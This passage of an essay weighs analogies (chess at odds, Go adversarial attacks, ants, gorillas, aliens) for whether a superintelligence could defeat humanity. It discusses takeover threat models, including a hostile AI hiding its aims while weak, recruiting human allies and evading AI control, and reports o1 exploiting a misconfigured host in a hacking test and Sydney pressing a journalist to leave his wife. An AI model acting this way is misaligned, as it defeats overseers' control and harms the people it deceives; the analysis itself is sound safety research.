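With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once the players have exchanged all the bishops and knights, the lead grows to 50%, at 27 points against 18, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. In the Elo system, a player rated about 380 points above an opponent is expected to score 90%, so the queen was worth roughly 2,800 points to titotal.

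When Stockfish gave up two bishops, each side won two games. When it gave up a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed another 30 to win one, a win rate of about 2%. When it gave up only a knight, titotal lost every game. These samples are small, and two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate from 7% to 93%. But the difference between the queen and the rook is far too large to be luck.

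The rook result is odd given the point values, since two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. titotal attributes it to the rook starting shut in a corner and being mostly useful late in the game. Until the rook got out, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish with equal pieces, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. A resource may therefore not help if its owner cannot use it early.

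These games refute the argument that titotal attributes to Miles, since Stockfish would have won without its queen if superiority alone decided the outcome. A weaker claim is that details don't matter when the gap in skill is large enough to overcome the gap in resources, but comparing the two gaps requires looking at the details. titotal also claims that there is always some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome. The size of that imbalance in a conflict with an AI system is unknown, but titotal grants that 30% more people would not be nearly enough, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered.

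### An engine trained to play from behind

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the experiment. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply to every move. When it starts without its queen, every line loses against best replies, so it does not favor lines that would confuse an amateur. Its developers also had little reason to prepare it for positions that never arise at the start of a real game. titotal had therefore tested a very strong player that ignores its opponent's weaknesses.

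Volunteers have since built engines that account for them. They started from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), is based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion among people who work on the project, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that training one of these engines took between 100,000 and 500,000 games. In each game, Leela starts with a piece missing and plays a network trained to imitate human players. Leela always has the same colour, so it learns to play from behind with that colour and learns how people play with the other. It can then look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

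At first, longer thinking helped only up to a point. As the engine searched further, it predicted the opponent's replies better, until it found replies that refuted its own tricks and went back to ordinary chess. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a method that keeps the simulated opponent fallible however long the search runs, which made these versions about 150 Elo points stronger against people online. They also avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) puts it in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. titotal used the same arithmetic to win from the other side, by making even exchanges while ahead.

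The most careful test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players rated from 1900 to 2463, from strong club players to international masters (the title below grandmaster). The players competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela took a few minutes for each whole game and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

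Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, the score the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 155 points above the opposition. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure, and some lost with accuracy above 90%. The players were probably better than their ratings, since most were aged 12 to 23 and young players improve faster than their ratings rise.

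Leela did better at faster speeds. Again playing without a rook, it won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The table lists this result with others, including two matches against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and one against Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz. Some games may appear in more than one row, since Nakamura is himself in the top 50.

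| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's points | Human's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 | 9 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | blitz | 14 | 2 |
| Queen, with the human missing a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 | 20 |

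The last row comes from March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table. Xiong eventually won the prize after losing more games than he won on his first day, and only one other player came at all close.

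Leela Chess Zero has also improved quickly at playing without its queen. In early 2024, its *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its level without a queen at about 1800 in rapid chess, which allows roughly 15 minutes a player. Lichess ratings are not directly comparable with FIDE's. A year later, Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cited a survey of blitz games in which a human needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had White. The shorter time limit accounts for part of the rise. titotal, who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with an extra queen, had a Lichess blitz rating of 1200, more than 1,500 points below the level needed to break even with Leela. Nakamura could only draw a match with an extra queen at bullet, where each player has about a minute.

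### How much the Leela results prove

The results have already contradicted some confident predictions. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* recalls that for decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any engine in slow chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argued that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush AlphaZero if it started without its queen. The paper reasoned that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points, so losing a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating from 3500 to about 1500. This prediction is false for Leela at blitz, though it may still be true for slow games against Leela and for AlphaZero, which nobody trained for odds games.

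Christopher Whittington, who has programmed chess engines since 1980, doubts that blitz proves anything, because people make dumb oversights at that speed. His objection has some merit. According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela's results in blitz and classical chess differ by about 600 Elo points, somewhat more than the usual 500-point gap in the quality of human play. Kaufman, who is 78, says he usually loses to the queen-odds version at blitz and usually beats it when he has more time. Kaufman (2026) replied to Whittington in *Queen for Knight challenge* that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a player rated 2200 with half an hour. If so, the blitz results show roughly how Leela would do against players rated several hundred points lower who have time to think.

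Who chooses to play also affects the online results. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs many games at 14 handicaps and explains why they probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Many also copy Leela's speed and play faster than they need to. The Jerusalem match avoided most of these problems, so its 31 games are stronger evidence than the sample size suggests.

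None of this refutes titotal's conclusion that some handicap is always too large. A commenter on the same data, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on the ninth or tenth attempt when it had no bishops or knights. Leela can recover from a handicap only if the human makes mistakes, and a human who played well enough would win every game at queen odds. Leela's designers therefore taught it to keep many pieces on the board, which gives the human more ways to go wrong. The vertical relation in the source is that the better player wins from behind because the weaker player errs and the game offers enough chances to provoke and exploit those errors.

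### Weak spots in very strong programs

Even in chess, a stronger player is not better at everything, though the word "superior" in Miles's argument suggests otherwise. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra rooks but no way to break through. Beginners can see that Black only has to move the king back and forth to draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw that the rules impose after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The standard version of Leela does no better.

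Stockfish's developers could probably fix this. But they accept a change only if it does well in test games Stockfish plays against itself, and blocked positions are too rare for the fix to have been worth the added complexity. The post concludes that an AI system could also beat us while failing at some things we find easy.

Go programs have a more serious weakness. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same method to win 14 out of 15 games without computer help during play.

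Attempts to repair KataGo have only partly worked. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training it on hand-made examples of the trick, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different type. Some of these changes stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

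A rating far above any human's does not protect a program from an opponent that has been able to practise against it. The attackers on KataGo and the versions of Leela built for odds games, in which Leela starts with fewer pieces, succeeded in much the same way, by modelling their particular opponent and practising many times. One of Leela's developers has suggested borrowing a search method from the attack on KataGo. These cases make it harder to treat skill as a single quantity that the Elo scale measures. For example, Stockfish is at least as good as Leela at ordinary chess but much worse at beating a human who has an extra queen.

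### What the result depends on

A determination rule, like the one that let Bob price his car from Sue's, would state which factors together fix the result of a game at odds. The results so far suggest something like

result = *F*(skill of each side, handicap, training for the handicap, time, complexity of the game).

Predictions about whether skill overcomes a material handicap go wrong if they leave out either training for the handicap or the time allowed. Stockfish and Leela differ mainly in that training, and the Jerusalem and blitz games were played at different time controls. Leela's training was so specific that, at queen odds, its break-even rating was 160 points lower when it played Black instead of White.

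The rule has to include each side's skill, not only the difference between them. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the rating gap at which giving up a knight makes a game even. Kaufman, rated about 2400, could give a knight to a player rated 1800, an 1800 player could give one to a 1400 player, and an 1100 player could give one to a 900 player. Among average eight-year-olds, a knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points, because they lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. This is why titotal's father could win without a queen against a child, while Stockfish could not against the adult.

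In a conflict with a superintelligence, the question would be whether humanity is more like the child or the adult. The same superiority would matter more or less depending on how well we used our resources, and we have no scale for measuring that or for rating either side.

We can count some of the things that make up the handicap, such as people, factories, weapons and power stations. But piece counts can mislead even in chess. Kaufman estimates from odds games that a rook is worth about 4 pawns at the start and a knight about 3, a much smaller gap than the textbook values of 5 and 3. We have no similar results for correcting our estimates of what real-world resources are worth. Many of humanity's resources may be like the rook in the corner, which can do little early in the game. An army, for example, has no effect on an AI system until somebody decides that there is something to fight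 and finds it.

Whether a superintelligence would have trained for the handicap depends partly on its developers. They could train it in simulated conflicts, or it might learn how people behave from reading what we have written. But it probably could not rehearse the real conflict. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument by advocates of AI control, which means restricting and monitoring AI systems so that they can do little harm even if they try. They argue that human testers who attack the safeguards can learn from a failure and try again, whereas an AI system that fails may be caught. Leela could lose many practice games without consequence before it began to beat grandmasters.

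In chess, a clock limits how long each player can think, and more time helps the human. In a conflict, thinking time would depend on who acts first and how quickly. AI systems already write and calculate much faster than people. But building things takes time whoever designs them, and a conflict that lasted for years would give humans many chances to think.

A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a careful child. Chess leaves more room for skill, and Go has a larger board and longer games, so some people expect a better player to be able to overcome a larger disadvantage in Go than in chess. One commenter on the AlphaZero post suggested extending this pattern to the real world, where the more intelligent side would have even more room to use its skill. But the pattern is based on only three games, complexity has no agreed measure, and the real world may also differ from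 these games in other ways.

Because we don't know any of the five factors, the chess analogy can't support a definite probability that a superintelligence would win. It still passes Bartha's test for an idea worth taking seriously, because humans make mistakes and an AI far better than we are at nearly all cognitive tasks would presumably be good at finding them. Chess also shows that a large enough advantage in intelligence can sometimes make up for a large disadvantage in resources, though titotal's nine wins show that it doesn't always.

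The Leela results also give limited support to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about smarter systems. With the handicap fixed, each improvement to Leela made its victory against a given player easier to predict. The trend stops where the handicap is too large for any skill to overcome. It doesn't show whether a conflict with humanity is beyond that point, which Yudkowsky and Soares need to know to be confident about the outcome.

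### Where chess differs from a real conflict

Some differences between chess and a conflict with an AI system bear directly on how a better player comes back from behind, so they may be critical disanalogies, though they don't all favour the same side.

Chess has fixed rules, whereas a superintelligence could invent new weapons or new ways to deceive people, which favours the side with more skill. But the laws of physics still apply to everyone, and AlphaZero found no shortcut even in chess. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and won by doing familiar things more consistently. Humans can also do things that chess forbids. A player can't unplug Stockfish in the middle of a game, but people now control the electricity and computers that an AI system needs. titotal gives the example of a missile heading for the AI's server farm, which would be hard to outthink. Which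 side benefits from the lack of fixed rules therefore depends on whether humans act before the AI system has time to invent something.

In chess both players see the whole board, but a real conflict involves secrets, which titotal counts in favour of the more intelligent side. One reply to titotal adds that the extra queen helps only if the human knows the game has begun, that a hostile system would not reveal itself while it was weak, and that noticing the deception would itself be a contest of intelligence. The reply is persuasive about a system that is already superintelligent, but weaker for earlier systems, which may make mistakes that reveal what they want and may not know what safeguards people have set up. Hidden information therefore favours whichever side is better at finding things out, and that could change as systems improve.

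In chess, one player controls all the pieces on a side, whereas humanity is made up of many states, companies and people who disagree. titotal would have done much worse if all 16 pieces had to agree before each move, so this difference probably favours the AI system, particularly if it can persuade some people to work for it. (Small forces have won partly through such allies, as the section on conquest discusses.) There may also be several AI systems with different goals, in which case the outcome depends on whether they help each other or the humans.

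Finally, chess players in a serious match must play without help. The organisers in Jerusalem took care to prevent cheating with a computer. A master with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would hardly ever lose. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Edelman make a similar point their main objection to the picture of a battle between humans and AI: humans will use every tool they have, including AI tools. They say the right comparison is between humans with AI helpers and an AI system that pursues its own plans, like a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. titotal similarly suggests that a less intelligent AI system under human control might beat a more intelligent one that is not.

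Barak and Edelman divide AI systems into those with short-term goals, such as writing a program that somebody can check, and those that pursue strategies over years. They expect most of the benefit of AI to come from short-term systems. They argue that long-term strategy has diminishing returns because the world contains so many people reacting to one another that, beyond some horizon, even the best planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. Elaborate plans of moves and countermoves, which work in chess, would then be of little use. Complexity increases the advantage of skill when it consists of patterns that a better player can learn, as in the progression from noughts and crosses to Go, but reduces it when it consists of events that nobody can predict. The world contains both kinds of complexity, in unknown proportions.

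As evidence, they cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees averaged 6.7, below doctors at 7.4 and economists at 7, though the executives earned three times as much as the doctors and about 3.6 times as much as the economists. This suggests that leading an organisation does not depend mainly on the kind of ability that tests measure. But the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest, so ability seems to matter somewhat. All of these people are also within the normal human range, which is a poor guide to what happens far outside it.

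Leela also shows that a player can come back from behind without an elaborate plan. It usually wins by keeping the position complicated, gaining a little from each of its opponent's small errors, and waiting for a serious one. A system that did the same in the world would need to react better than its opponents each time something unexpected happened, but it would not need to predict events years ahead.

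The point about helpers holds up better against this than the point about strategy, but it depends on how good the helpers are and whose side they are on. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train AI agents that work through long tasks on their own, and the two kinds of system are now harder to keep apart. If the helpers are much weaker than the system they are meant to guard against, the gap in skill remains. If they are nearly as strong, people have to be sure they can trust the helpers, which a chess player taking advice from Stockfish does not have to worry about.

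## The ant analogy and whether a superior being would disregard us

People use the ant analogy to ask whether a superintelligence would see us as an opponent at all. Hawking compared us to ants living where a reservoir is to be built, to argue that a superintelligence might destroy us without wishing us any harm. Others say "we don't trade with ants" in reply to the hope that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to deal with us. People also use ants to suggest a gap so wide that we could neither understand what a superior being was doing nor stop it.

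The source is the same each time, but the projected feature changes, and so does the fact about ants that produces it.

| Conclusion about superintelligence | Projected feature | What produces it in the source |
|---|---|---|
| It would harm us through indifference | The stronger side's projects destroy the weaker side in passing | People want the land and give the ants no weight |
| It would not trade with us | The two sides make no bargains | Ants have nothing to offer, or cannot agree to anything |
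| We could not understand or resist it | The weaker side cannot follow or prevent what the stronger side does | Ants have no concept of a dam and no influence over its builders |

A difference between ants and humans can therefore defeat one of these arguments without affecting another. For example, unlike ants, we can talk, which matters a great deal for trade but might not protect us from a builder who did not care whether we lived.

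### Harm without malice

Hawking was answering a teacher who had described AI software as having no motives and merely optimising a function that people wrote. He did not dispute this. In the answers that Tegmark reprinted, he says that a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and that we are in trouble if those goals aren't aligned with ours. So the argument requires only that the AI has a large project that uses up something we need to live, and that the AI gives our survival no weight.

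Omohundro's point that resources help with almost any goal gives some reason to expect such a project, but the ant analogy gives no reason to expect indifference to us. People ignore ants because nothing in our evolution or upbringing made us care about them, and what an AI cares about will have quite different causes.

Ants as a whole also do better than Hawking's example suggests. Biologists estimate that about 20 quadrillion are alive, and the reservoir in his example would kill only the colonies in one valley. Reasoning only from ants, we would expect a superior being to destroy an occasional town and leave everyone else alone. A warning about all of humanity needs the further premise that an AI's projects would take far more from us than ours have taken from ants.

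Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues against the claim that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, about the same fraction. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. The same arithmetic implies that an AI that cared about us even slightly could keep us alive with very little of the sun's energy, so the size of the solar system is weak evidence either way.

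Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than some of it. He argues that companies keep training AI systems on harder problems, which produces systems that do not give up. His example is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system on the host machine, and used it to launch a new copy of the server with a command to print the secret file. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that it produces a desire for unlimited resources, because o1 was pursuing the goal it had been given.

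### What ants could do for us

Katja Grace (2023) thinks people who say that we don't trade with ants assume that ants have nothing of value, and that we would simply take it if they did. In her view, this treats trade as swapping existing goods, when much of its value comes from one side doing something the other needs. Ants could clean the inside of pipes and the outside of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, check inside a wall for smoke, or leave our houses before we poison them. We can't get any of this by force, and killing ants gives us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

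Grace also estimated what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, or about $3 of sugar. She raises this to $5, because the ants would need a reason to give up foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on a small cafeteria's floor. The colony could therefore clean that floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, even though sweeping is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

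She argues that we nevertheless don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them, so we can't tell them what we want or offer them something in return. She allows that language may not be the only obstacle, since an ant may also lack the concepts for a bargain or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. But a simple bargain would require little understanding. If ants could understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey, both sides would gain.

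Grace argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them, and that this reason won't apply to AI systems, which can communicate with us. A superintelligence may have concepts that we could never grasp, but it would not need them to tell us to move out of the way. She concedes that ants can do many things we cannot, whereas AI systems will probably at some point be able to do everything we can do. She expects that we might still be useful in some niches for a while after AI becomes powerful.

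Other animals give her partial support. At a temple in Bali, macaques steal visitors' hats and glasses and return them in exchange for food. This trade between species takes hardly any language, though it works because the monkeys hold something visitors can't easily take back. By contrast, dogs understand many commands and rewards, yet people rarely bargain with them, because we own them and have bred them over many generations to want to do much of what we want. Communication is therefore not enough for trade if the stronger side has a better way to get what it wants.

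### Cheaper replacements

According to one reply to Grace, we could trade with ants only if we could communicate with them easily, they kept their bargains, and they did some tasks reliably. Most importantly, we would have to be unable to make something that did the same work with fewer resources, including a new breed of ant that ate less. The reply claims that this last condition would fail between a superintelligence and humans, because some technology could do anything a human does with fewer resources.

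The LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* argues similarly that ants would be useful to us partly because we can't build reliable robots that small, whereas a superintelligence could build better robots than us if it needed them. In the discussion, its author also doubts that language would help, because a talking ant still couldn't understand most of what we wanted from it, and we might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted. This seems right about spying, one of the jobs on Grace's list, but a talking ant could probably understand a request to leave the kitchen.

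A commenter there defended Grace's conclusion by arguing that we would gladly give mosquitoes stored cattle blood if they stopped biting us, and that we don't offer it because they can't agree to anything. An opponent answered that we may soon be able to wipe mosquitoes out. The commenter replied that a rational agent chooses the way to reach its goal that takes the fewest resources, and that feeding mosquitoes might well take fewer than exterminating them. The opponent then pointed out that an AI would spend resources on killing us only once, and from then on could use the space and energy we had been using.

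The argument now depends on the resources needed to replace people, which would change over time. AI systems currently need us to build their chips and run their power stations, so replacing us would take a great deal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this kind of dependence. In the model, a shock that reduces the number of AI systems also reduces the harm they do to people, so an AI population that cannot recover without humans is less dangerous even if it is not well aligned. The paper warns that this dependence may weaken.

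### Comparative advantage

Some people answer the point about replacement with an idea from economics that goes back to David Ricardo. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with invented numbers:

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video |
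|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses to make one video, while the person could make only one. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video using 10 joules instead of 20. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video benefits both.

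The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, but a stronger party may not leave the weaker one alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) makes this point with Ricardo's own example, in which England needs 220 hours to make a unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both gain by specialising, and either could refuse to trade. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on the dictator. The hamburger example also leaves out the possibility of force. Trading saves the AI 10 joules per video. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Taking the energy is better for the AI than trading unless doing so uses more than 9,990 joules.

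A weaker party that is free to refuse may still earn too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the theory of comparative advantage identifies who should do which job to maximise total output, but does not ensure that everyone flourishes. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but according to one commenter on the post about them, their number in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. It has since risen to about 6.65 million, probably because people enjoy riding.

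The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay reposted on Noahpinion in 2026. Suppose an AI system could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor would produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the medical work to the human. This works as long as something limits AI but not people, and Smith thinks computing power does. Energy and land limit people too. If the owners of AI systems could outbid everyone else for energy, people might be unable to afford food. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from using too much energy or land.

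Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also relies on computing power being scarce, but it discusses a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which scarcity may not guarantee a living wage. Wages in the model converge to the cost of the computing power that could replicate a worker's skills. If that cost fell below the price of food and shelter, people would need another source of income.

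Smith assumes that people own the AI systems and that governments can restrain them, and he lists the loss of that ownership as a separate worry. His argument is sound under those assumptions. But someone who brings up ants is usually asking what would happen if a superintelligence did not have to obey our laws, and comparative advantage offers little protection in that case.

### Two mappings of the same source

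Gentner's structure-mapping theory helps to explain why both sides can claim the ants. The source contains more than one connected system of relations. Each of the following tables pairs people with the AI and ants with people. In the first, the stronger side ignores the weaker:

| People and ants | AI and people |
|---|---|
| People are far more powerful than ants | The AI is far more powerful than people |
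| People want land that ants live on | The AI wants resources that people live on |
| People give the ants' survival no weight | The AI gives people's survival no weight |
| Together, these facts cause people to destroy nests | Together, these facts cause the AI to destroy us |

In the second, the lack of a shared language prevents a bargain:

| People and ants | AI and people |
|---|---|
| Ants could do work that people want | People could do work that the AI wants |
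| People could pay ants in sugar | The AI could pay people |
| People and ants share no language | The AI and people share no language |
| The missing language causes them to make no bargain, though both would gain | The missing language causes them to make no bargain, though both would gain |

Both mappings are consistent, and each has three relations causally linked to an outcome. The systematicity principle therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either. Anyone could change that by describing one system in more detail, for example by adding that the builder wants the land for a dam and the dam for electricity. The mapping with the added detail would then score higher, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

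AI systems can already talk to people, and the third row of the second table is false. Grace's objection depends on that mismatch, but whether the mismatch undermines the analogy depends on why ants fare badly. If they fare badly because they can't talk to us, we can infer little from their fate about creatures that can, and our shared language with AI is a critical disanalogy. If they fare badly because people give them no weight, language is as irrelevant as the lid on the punctured vessel that Gentner's program compared with a house. The two sides can agree on every fact about ants and still disagree about which of those facts cause ants to fare badly.

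We can test what causes the ants' destruction by changing one fact at a time. If the ants in Hawking's valley could talk but the builder still gave them no weight, the builder would flood them anyway, because they have nothing the builder needs and cannot delay the dam. If the builder cared about the ants but could not talk to them, somebody could move the nest. Indifference is therefore the cause in the valley. Communication could matter more in a kitchen, where getting rid of ants takes time and poison. A householder who could offer the ants honey to leave might do so without caring about them.

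The better mapping for AI therefore depends on whether we would have something it wanted or could get in its way. At present we have plenty that AI systems need, so we are more like the ants in the kitchen. People who expect a superintelligence to replace us think we would end up like the ants in the valley.

### Gorillas

Ants can sometimes withstand human efforts to destroy them. Starting in 1957, the United States spent more than $100 million trying to eradicate imported fire ants, but they kept spreading. Fire ants breed quickly and live underground in enormous numbers. Humans have none of these advantages, so the comparison with ants is too optimistic about our ability to resist a superior being.

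Gorillas make a closer analogy than ants, because like us they are large, easy to find and slow to breed. Russell uses them in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where the "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep control of their own future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide.

The projected feature in the gorilla analogy is dependence, which requires neither indifference nor a failure to communicate. Mountain gorillas numbered about 250 in the early 1980s and now number more than 1,000, because governments and conservationists protected them and tourists pay to see them. Grauer's gorillas, which live in the eastern Congo, declined by about three-quarters in some twenty years, largely because of hunting. In both cases people decided the outcome, though some of them cared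 a great deal about gorillas and others did not. The gorilla analogy therefore supports a milder conclusion than Hawking's ant analogy, but gives its conclusion stronger support.

It is less clear what gives people this power over gorillas. An unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, and our ancestors lived in Africa for millions of years without controlling the gorillas' future. That control came with farming, guns and governments, which rest on knowledge accumulated over many generations. An AI system trained on our writing would start with much of that knowledge and might add to it faster than we could. But gorillas never had science or governments, so their case doesn't show how a weaker side with both would fare.

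### The weaker side built the stronger one

People will have some say in what an AI cares about, whereas ants and gorillas had no say in how evolution shaped people. Russell notes that the ancestors of gorillas did create the human lineage, but only by accident. AI developers choose what to train a system to do, test it before releasing it, and can partly inspect what happens inside it. They can also retrain it or shut it down while it is still too weak to prevent this. These differences bear directly on the weight the AI gives to our survival, the most important row of the first table.

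If developers could reliably make an AI system care about people, this would be a critical difference from the ant case, and the argument from indifference would fail. They cannot yet do this, so the difference only weakens the argument. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* adds that human control over which systems to fund, deploy and copy does not necessarily produce the behaviour people intend. People could favour the systems that serve humanity, but if everybody shares the benefits equally, each person gains by leaving the burden to others.

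Designing a system also helps only if the designers can tell it what they want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants that have managed to align humans with ant interests. In one version, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, and an epidemic kills many of the colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms and release them next to the nests. In a third, the humans may only give advice, and they can't explain infection to an ant. Even humans who protect the ants well do so by filling the galaxy with laboratories and keeping the ants on Earth, because "the Ant Hill is a sacred concept". Conitzer finds no version completely satisfactory.

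Conitzer explains that he uses an analogy as an illustration because no human can give a direct example of an option that no human could think of. He accepts that the analogy fails in one respect, since humans created AI, but he is asking only what successful alignment would look like. He sets aside how anyone could achieve it and whether the AI would want to obey.

The illustration is persuasive only if the gap between us and a superintelligence would be like the gap between ants and us. Hawking thought that machines might eventually exceed us in intelligence by more than we exceed snails. But a superintelligence need not be that far ahead, and Conitzer suggests that many people who work on alignment have a smaller gap in mind. If the gap is smaller, people could often check results they could never have found. An amateur who would have missed Stockfish's winning move can still recognise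 checkmate, whereas an ant could not understand an anteater farm even if someone explained it.

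## The alien analogy and whether AI would be a foreign mind

The ant comparison is about how far above us a superior being might be. The alien comparison adds that the being comes from outside humanity, and people draw two separate conclusions from it. One is that we should prepare for AI as we would for the arrival of a superior species. The other is that AI would think and want differently from us, so our knowledge of people would be a poor guide to it. The first conclusion could hold even if AI turned out to be very like us.

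### Russell's alien arguments

Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that people had ignored Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would one day take control. He said it was as if aliens had emailed us about their impending arrival and we had replied, "Humanity is currently out of the office." He added that humanity was now back and had read the email (transcript in Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI Regulation*, 2023). In a 2014 article, Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek used a similar message from space to complain that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

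This argument takes the judgement that it would be foolish not to prepare from the story and applies it to AI. We make that judgement in the story because the sender is much stronger than us, is on its way, and has intentions we don't know, not because it is strange. If the message came from a lost branch of humanity with far better technology, we would prepare just as urgently.

Russell doesn't assume that AI would be strange, either. In the same statement he said that language models, which learn to imitate people, probably absorb "all-too-human goals". In his written testimony, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he explains that people choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, gaining public office or persuading somebody to marry them. A model that learns to imitate those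 choices may also learn the purposes, as separate "modes" that something in a conversation can switch on. His example is Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, which spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Such goals may be inconsistent, since millions of people with different aims wrote the training text. But they would be familiar, and a very capable system that wanted public office would be worrying because we know what people do to get it.

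A better objection to the preparation argument is that we may not know what to prepare for. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether anyone would call it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Hanson replies in his Overcoming Bias review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that we know much less about AI than about such an asteroid, since we have been told only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us in some way. He thinks the AI warning is more like a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when the best response would have been to build up general resources and wait.

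The disagreement is easier to see as a rough inequality. Preparing now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*,

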